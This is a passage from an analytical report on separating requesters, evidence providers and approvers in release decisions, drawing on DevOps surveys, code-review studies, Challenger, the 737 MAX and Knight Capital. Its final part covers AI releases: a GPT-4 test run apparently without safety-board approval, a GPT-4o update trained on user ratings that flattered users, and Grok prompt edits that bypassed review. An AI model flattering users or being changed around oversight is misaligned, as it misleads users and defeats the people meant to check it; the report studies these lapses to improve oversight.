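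Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval did not correlate with the change fail rate, the share of changes that damage a service and need a repair. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

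DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) repeated the test with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA sorted them into four groups based on their reports of how often they released, how long a finished change took to go live, how quickly they restored a failed service and what share of changes failed. In the best group, changes typically went live within a day and at most 15% failed, while in the worst, changes took one to six months and 46% to 60% failed. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the worst group.

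DORA also checked whether releases failed less often under formal approval and found no evidence that they did. Approval might even raise the failure rate, and DORA's data supported one reason why. If each approval takes weeks, teams save up changes and release them in large batches, and a batch of thirty changes has more ways to fail than a single change.

This is a serious objection to a separate approver. The delay is worthwhile only if the second reviewer stops bad releases, so if approval boards stop almost none, no amount of delay is justified.

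However, the 2.6 figure makes the survey evidence look stronger than it is. Two of DORA's four measures are about speed, so a procedure that adds a wait pushes a team towards the worst group even if it does no other harm. That group was also only 12% of the sample, so even at 2.6 times the average rate, only about 31% of organisations with formal approval would have been in it.

The main rival explanation is that failures lead organisations to create approval boards. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Suppose a company's release failure rate is 30%, and adding a board cuts it to 20%. In a survey, that company still looks worse than one with a 10% rate that never needed a board. Size may matter too, because organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and they tend to have both heavy procedures and software with many interdependent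 parts. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) likewise associated less manual approval with more effective change management, but a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In these surveys, a failed change is also mostly one that caused an outage or a fault that the team noticed and repaired. The release of an assistant that gives dangerous answers quickly and reliably would count as a success. The surveys are good evidence about the routine faults that approval boards mostly deal with, but poor evidence about rare and severe harm.

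### Peer review as a form of separation

DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and proposes a less burdensome way to prevent it. A colleague on the same team, rather than the person who made the change, approves it, and automated tests catch common faults. The company can also set limits that a colleague's approval cannot override, for example by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a certain amount.

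Peer review is the dynamic form of separation of duties, because a developer may approve a colleague's change but not their own. It is faster than review by a board because the reviewer already knows the code and doesn't have to wait for a monthly meeting. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. That supports choosing a release officer from another product's team over a committee of distant managers.

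According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, the 2018 results also showed that teams with no approval process did better, as teams with peer review did. This result is harder to reconcile with separation of duties. The teams with no approval process may have had simple products on which mistakes did little harm, but the surveys provide no evidence that a second signature by itself prevents failures.

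Peer review also separates only the author of a change from its approver. If Ana and Ben both work for the product lead who wants the update out on Friday, approving each other's code does not give anyone the power to refuse the release.

DORA's advice is compatible with a separate decision about whether to release. It recommends that boards stop checking individual changes and instead advise on decisions that weigh speed to market against business risk. Friday's choice about an update with six or seven dangerous answers is such a decision. In the 2018 results, requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate significantly with performance. A developer could therefore let colleagues approve minor prompt edits and send a new model or a loosened safeguard to the release officer, without expecting its ordinary work to slow down much.

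### Code review and later defects

Studies of code review come closer to testing self-approval. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a folder of code), they measured what share of changes somebody had reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

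Their published counts allow a simple comparison between components in which every change went through review and all the others.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

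In the raw defect counts, review looks very useful in Qt 5.1 and harmful in ITK, but only the Qt 5.1 difference was statistically significant in McIntosh and colleagues' test for fewer defects under full review. Raw counts mislead if developers review the riskiest code most carefully, so McIntosh and colleagues built statistical models that controlled for code size, earlier defects and the number of authors. In those models, more review was associated with fewer defects, but the association was significant in only two of the four releases.

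The researchers then looked at how people reviewed changes, using only the fully reviewed components. In Qt 5.0, components with more self-approved changes, which nobody but the author had approved, had more defects. The model predicted at least one defect in a typical component once 16% of its changes were self-approved, and five once the share reached 84%. Those numbers exaggerate the effect a little, because the researchers rounded fractions of a defect up to the next whole number. Self-approval made no significant difference in Qt 5.1 or ITK.

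Approval without discussion was a more consistent warning sign. In all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test, components had more defects when more of their changes went through without a comment from a colleague. A second person's signature may therefore matter less than whether that person engages with the change. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also linked reviewers' expertise to quality. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) collects other studies in which defects were more likely when reviewers had less experience or knew the project less well.

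The results did not replicate well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added several releases of Google's Chrome browser. For Qt 5.0, their model explained 62% of the variation in defects when it included the review measures and 61% when it did not. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%. Self-approval had little influence, and the effect of other review measures varied between releases.

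Krutauz and colleagues suggest instead that code with existing problems gets both poor review and new defects. Components with more self-approved changes also had more past defects, and past defects were among the best predictors of later ones. When they discussed the results with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures such as past defects.

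Neither study compares review with no review, though. Qt's developers had reviewed 10,003 of the 10,163 changes in version 5.0, and Chrome requires a review of every change, so these projects are a poor place to measure the effect of review itself. The studies are better evidence that extra review adds little once a project already reviews almost everything.

### Strong risk managers at banks

Data on banks are more relevant to rare and severe losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. Banks scored higher if their chief risk officer had more standing, measured partly by whether the officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also took account of the board's risk committee.

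Banks with stronger, more independent risk management in 2006, as measured by their scores, held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and faced a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the data to 1995–2010. In that data, strong, independent risk management again went with a lower risk of extreme losses, and with higher returns on assets. During the crisis, high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better share performance.

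A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous securities and hire a powerful risk officer, so the officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. These checks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because new management could have made a bank more cautious and strengthened its risk department in the same years.

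The bank study's results do not conflict with DORA's, because DORA measured everyday failures and the bank study measured the risk of large losses, which becomes visible in a crisis. A company that judged its risk officer on five quiet years might see only the deals the officer had delayed. A release officer faces the same problem if most updates are harmless but one in several hundred is not.

The index in the bank study measures a risk officer's influence. Influential officers may change decisions by argument, by limits on trading or by formal refusal, so the study is not direct evidence for a veto. It more clearly supports giving a release officer the pay and standing of a senior executive than any particular form of approval.

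### Fraud with missing or overridden controls

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%.

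Override of controls was about equally common in frauds by employees, managers and executives, at 19% or 20% in each group. A company should therefore log everyone's overrides, including those by an engineer who borrows a password, not just the chief executive's. Frauds by executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for those by employees, and lasted 23 months, compared with 8.

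The percentages don't measure how much controls reduce fraud, because every organisation in the survey was a victim. If 33% of companies without fraud also lacked controls, lacking them would be unrelated to fraud. ACFE also compared victims with each other and found that frauds lasted a median of 10 months where managers regularly reviewed accounts and processes, and 18 months where they didn't. But better-run companies probably have both more reviews and more alert staff, so the reviews may explain only part of the difference.

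Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 when three or more people colluded. This difference fits the theory of separation of duties. Separation may have kept people acting alone away from the largest sums, although large schemes may simply need more people. These figures have limited relevance to AI releases, because most failures of self-approval involve no dishonesty.

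### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a more independent approver than any release officer inside a company. A drug company requests approval and supplies most of the evidence, but government scientists decide. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for promising to decide on most applications by a deadline. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of those deadlines in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

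Approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs the FDA approved at other times, those it approved in the final two months had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and about 4.4 times the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are rough, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed the underlying data. In 2012, a further analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

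Time pressure is a plausible but unproven cause of the later problems. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to assess, so they reach the deadline more often and also cause more problems afterwards. But the most difficult applications should also be common among decisions made after the deadline, which the 2008 study included in its comparison group.

If deadline pressure is the cause, separating the roles is not enough. The FDA's reviewers did not work for the companies whose drugs they assessed, yet a deadline may still have weakened their decisions. At the invented company, the release officer could answer to the board and still feel pressure to decide before Monday's customer trial. The officer needs the power to postpone a decision without having to justify it to the product lead. The company can also check for the FDA's pattern by comparing how often it withdraws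 updates the officer approved on the last possible day with how often it withdraws those approved earlier.

### Reviewers' capacity when AI doubles the output

AI puts approvers under a different kind of time pressure by giving them much more to review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

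| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were proposing them, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. There were therefore about twice as many changes per reviewer, and the typical change was also longer. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total had also grown, the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold.

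The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. This suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approve work beyond it with little scrutiny. That is worrying because McIntosh and colleagues found that approval without discussion was the warning sign that appeared in every release they could test.

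Yet the company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Automated reviewers may have replaced the human ones well, or much of the earlier human review may have achieved little. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had newer software and larger AI budgets than most. The result is reassuring about the first few weeks after a change, but much less reassuring about faults that take a year to appear.

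*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of changes without traces of AI met that standard throughout the period studied. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors.

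The contributors who automated most, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had review rates below 30%. The same kind of contributor already had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who they are and what they work on. These figures cover changes to public code, not decisions to release a model, which may get far more attention.

Approval of a whole release is also easier to protect than review of every line, because a company makes far fewer releases than code changes. But a release officer whose weekly requests suddenly double from five to ten will probably respond as the reviewers did. He et al. advise companies to plan for review as they plan for output, and to decide in advance which changes don't need a human reviewer. For releases, the company could cap each officer's weekly requests and make the rest wait, which would give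 the product lead a reason to ask for a second release officer.

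## Case reports from spaceflight, aviation and finance

Official investigators question the people involved and read their internal messages, so they can help explain why someone gave way in a meeting better than surveys and defect counts covering thousands of releases can. They have investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading at Knight Capital in 2012.

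### Challenger and the night before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, allowing hot gas to escape. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the decision to launch from participants' testimony.

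On paper, NASA separated the roles. Morton Thiokol was the evidence provider. It built the boosters and certified in writing that they were ready to fly. The booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center were the closest thing to a requester, because they endorsed that certificate and argued for the launch. The approvers were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and his superior Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at NASA.

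The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had the worst leak of hot gas past a main seal. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. In practice, Marshall could therefore launch only if Thiokol changed its recommendation.

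Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. The senior manager in the room then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers made the final decision, and Thiokol faxed Marshall a signed recommendation to launch. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views to accommodate a major customer.

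Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had moved. At earlier reviews he had always had to show Marshall that the booster was ready. That night he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. An evaluation lead would be in the same position if the product lead accepted the 7 dangerous answers in 1,000 and then asked for proof that they would hurt somebody.

The officials who approved the launch heard nothing of Thiokol's objections. Thiokol communicated with them through Marshall, where Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level. When he spoke to Aldrich by telephone late that night about the booster recovery ships, he did not mention the O-rings. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the conference ended. Marshall's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory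 capacity. The commission's chairman later asked four senior officials, including Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, whether they had known about Thiokol's objections, and all four said no.

The case includes a clear example of self-approval. In July 1985, after a flight on which a main seal had failed to seat properly, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, a designation for safety problems serious enough to justify holding back a launch. According to the commission, Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it for six consecutive flights. NASA's rules required his office to tell the programme manager about launch constraints, but it did not, so neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one.

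NASA also had safety and quality staff, and the Rogers Commission was surprised that they were absent from the launch discussions. Nobody thought to invite them to the telephone conference, and they had no seat on the team that managed the countdown. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, two people's combined time on the shuttle's reliability and quality came to about a third of one full-time job.

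A stronger safety office might have noticed the trend in the boosters' main joints. Inspectors found only one O-ring problem there in the first nine flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards had one. NASA and Thiokol gradually came to treat the joint as what the Rogers Commission calls an acceptable flight risk, without anyone outside the project deciding whether the risk was still worth taking.

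### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the plane's nose down, until the pilots could not recover.

An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. Boeing was the requester and produced most of the evidence. The FAA was the approver, but the law lets it delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. These authorised representatives act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

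*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, describes how much of the plane's certification work the FAA delegated to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA still issued the certificate, but employees of Boeing, the company requesting it, were responsible for most of the work behind it.

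In the same month, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In answer to another question, 29% said they were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but employees can know how to report it and still be afraid to do so.

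People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, and "undue pressure" can mean anything from a threat to an annoying email. But Boeing ran the survey, and the company is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem on purpose. The survey also came less than a year after Boeing had promised the FAA, in a settlement, that the two people in charge of the representatives would not advocate for the company.

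The committee found four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new would have brought more scrutiny and more pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2016 a representative asked others at Boeing how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how a faulty sensor would affect it, but did not raise these questions with the FAA. Repeated activation and a faulty sensor were central causes of both crashes.

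The representatives often had no duty to tell the FAA what they knew, so on many points the approver depended on the requester's employees to volunteer bad news about their own company's product.

Boeing also gave MCAS more authority over the plane in 2016, and did not repeat several of the tests it had run on the earlier version. According to Courthouse News, which covered a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about changes to the flight-control system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not. The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three months after the first crash.

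Handing every task back to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem, because the FAA's independence was also in doubt. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues didn't report them.

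### The reforms after the crashes

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the structure for delegating work to Boeing did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. If both findings are right, following the rules more strictly would not have solved the problem. The auditors made 14 recommendations and list two as still open, neither of them about the representatives' independence. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that they also wanted the FAA to concentrate its oversight where the risk was greatest. An earlier audit had found that FAA inspectors often caught minor faults such as paperwork errors.

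Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the representatives, and it required the FAA to approve each new one. It also allows larger fines for undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Larger fines were overdue, since Boeing had recently paid $1.21 million, about half an hour of gross profit at its 2018 rate, to settle two cases that both included allegations of undue pressure.

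Pressure on the people producing evidence continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. A later committee document describes undue pressure as a continuing problem that the FAA was investigating. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The panel was particularly concerned about salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs. A product lead who writes an evaluation lead's annual review has the same influence over that person's pay and risk of being laid off.

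### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an order in October 2013 describing how this happened. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight Capital had written software to take part in a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the days before the programme opened, a technician copied the new code to the servers that sent out the firm's orders, but missed one of the eight. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server on the morning the programme opened, the old function started.

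Power Peg was designed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much of an order had been filled, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. As a result, the function no longer stopped when an order was filled. While handling 212 small customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and none did. The check would have needed little expertise, since it only meant comparing the files on eight machines. An automatic comparison of file fingerprints would have found the mismatch in seconds.

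Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. That made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

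The business wanted the new software live by 1 August, which made it the requester. Nobody filled the other two roles for the installation, so no one gathered evidence that all eight servers matched, and no one had to be satisfied that they did before trading began. The failure was one person's unchecked mistake and involved no pressure on a reluctant engineer or significant conflict of interest. A second technician might also have missed the eighth server, so an automatic limit on the firm's total trading would have been a valuable further safeguard.

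### Flights and approvals that ended well

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they know which warnings mattered. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the evidence was less clear. The coldest flight had the worst leak, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that a limit of 53°F might keep it on the ground until April.

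None of this made the launch a good decision. Thiokol's engineers did not need to be certain to ask NASA to stay within its experience. The commission believed that fully informed officials would very probably have waited, but it based this partly on what those officials said after seven people had died. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and had slowly learned to see damaged seals as normal. The commission put more weight on managers' failure to pass on what they knew, and *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that the commission's account has dominated discussion of the accident.

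The more serious gap is that nobody investigates the approvals that caused no harm. According to the House committee, the FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Yet US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Someone looking only at those figures might conclude that letting manufacturers approve their own work was safe.

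That conclusion would be too generous, because many of the aircraft flying in those years dated from a time when the FAA did more of the work itself, and the count excludes the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. But the figures do show that delegation doesn't usually end in disaster. Other trading firms may also have let one technician install software unchecked in 2012 and lost nothing, but nobody knows how many.

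### Where a second approver would have been enough

| Case | Requester | Evidence provider | Approver | How the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Marshall's booster managers | Thiokol | Senior NASA officials | Thiokol gave way, and the approvers never heard its objections |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | FAA, mostly through Boeing employees | Representatives kept quiet, and the FAA did not know what to ask |
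| Knight Capital | The trading business | Nobody | Nobody | One technician's mistake went unchecked |

Of these cases, Knight is the one that a rule requiring a second person would most likely have prevented, as long as the rule covered the installation as well as the decision to go ahead. Even if a release officer had approved the software in July on excellent test results, Knight would still have lost the money. The second person would have needed no special courage to report the mistake on the eighth server, because nobody at the firm wanted that server to be wrong.

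A rule against self-approval would have barred the representatives from approving Boeing's work, since Boeing employed them. It is harder to judge whether the rule would have prevented the crashes. FAA engineers doing the same tasks would have had no career at Boeing to protect, and might have asked why a system that could push the nose down relied on one sensor. But they would still have needed someone to tell them about the changes to MCAS and the 10-second test. The representatives therefore also needed a duty to report such things to the FAA, and protection when they did.

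The rule would have helped least with the Challenger launch, because the requester and the approvers were already different people. It might have helped earlier, because if Mulloy had needed someone else's signature to waive his own launch constraint, Aldrich or Moore would probably have learned about the seals six flights sooner. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers needed a refusal that their own managers could not withdraw under pressure from the customer, and a way to reach Moore without going through Marshall.

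Protection also has to continue after the decision. When McDonald told the commission what had happened, Thiokol took away much of his job and gave it back only after members of Congress objected. An engineer who saw this would reasonably conclude that speaking up was safe only with support from Congress.

An AI developer could build the lessons of Challenger into its release form with little effort. The evaluation lead would send the results directly to the release officer, not through the product team. If anyone changed a recommendation from no to yes, the form would show both versions, who made the change, and the new evidence that persuaded them. With such a form, Thiokol would have had to list four managers' names and hardly any new evidence on the night before the launch, and Moore would have seen the list.

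## Case reports from AI developers

Most public knowledge of AI release decisions comes from the developers, and the rest from former employees, journalists and a few outside evaluators. No official commission has investigated an AI release as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated the Challenger launch.

| Case | Requester | Evidence provider | Approver | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
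| GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Not public | Joint Microsoft–OpenAI board, reportedly bypassed | A former OpenAI employee |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not named | OpenAI staff and a small group of users | Not named | Users, then OpenAI |
| Grok prompt change, May 2025 | Not named | Nobody, as far as xAI has said | Nobody | Users, then xAI |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | METR |
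| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Nobody | Not public | Its chief executive announced the stop | Anthropic |

### Bing's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI run a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. According to Microsoft, the board reviews models that exceed agreed capability thresholds before they are first released or used in a product. Microsoft says the board has reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

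In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly before the board had approved it. The public did not know about the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's new chatbot had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft was referring to the preview that opened in February, not the earlier test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the test public in June 2024 when he told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had run it without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that it had, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the review can still be true, because the review could have happened after the test.

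The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2025, writes that the company's directors found out about the test by accident. By her account, an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Some of the people who remember these events later took part in the attempt to remove Altman, so their accounts need some caution. A signed approval for each version would have shown what the safety board had approved without relying on anyone's memory.

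Microsoft could run the test because it had the model and the servers, and apparently nothing on those servers checked for the board's approval. Microsoft also went ahead with the wider launch despite OpenAI's advice. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into a search engine. Neither company appears to have announced any change to the joint board's procedure in response to the test in India.

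### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

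OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, thought that it "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody had formally listed sycophancy as something to look for, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

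OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' concerns or launch it because the numbers were good. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as a reward during training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both. Only the expert testers measured something different. OpenAI had also tested the training changes individually, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

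Staff gave shorter explanations in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who blamed a system message with unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Unlike McLaughlin, the company later attributed the problem to training. Both the system message and training could have contributed, but an investigator who had stopped at the system message would have fixed the wrong thing.

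The company writes "we" throughout its account and names neither a requester nor an approver, so outsiders can't tell whether this was self-approval. The testers' doubts reached whoever decided, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections. An independent release officer might well have made the same choice, given two sets of good numbers and only the testers' feeling against them. A more useful rule would have been to hold an update when an expert doubts it, until someone has looked into the doubt. Two more days of testing would have done little harm, because the change to ChatGPT's personality wasn't urgent.

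OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the ratings were good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Under the new process, it explicitly approves a model's behaviour before each launch, but it did not say who gives the approval.

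Insiders had made a different complaint about the original GPT-4o a year earlier. Three anonymous sources told the Sun Journal that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet the May 2024 launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The team compressed the tests into a week, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. Outsiders cannot check how much pressure the team felt, but the early invitation suggests that the leaders expected the model to pass, which makes it harder for anyone to report a failure.

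### An edit to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, adding an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

xAI required a code review for changes to the prompt. In the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around the review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the company reversed the change. xAI did not explain how the person avoided the review, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what happened to the people involved.

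It was the second such episode in three months. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation in February. Grok's prompt then included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had not asked anyone first. If one person could still change the live prompt alone in May, staff were instructed to get changes reviewed, but no technical control enforced this.

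After the May incident, xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, and Newsday quotes the company as saying it hoped the public would comment on every change. Publication is a compensating control, since anyone can object to an edit afterwards. It depends on the published prompt being the one that is running, which readers can't verify.

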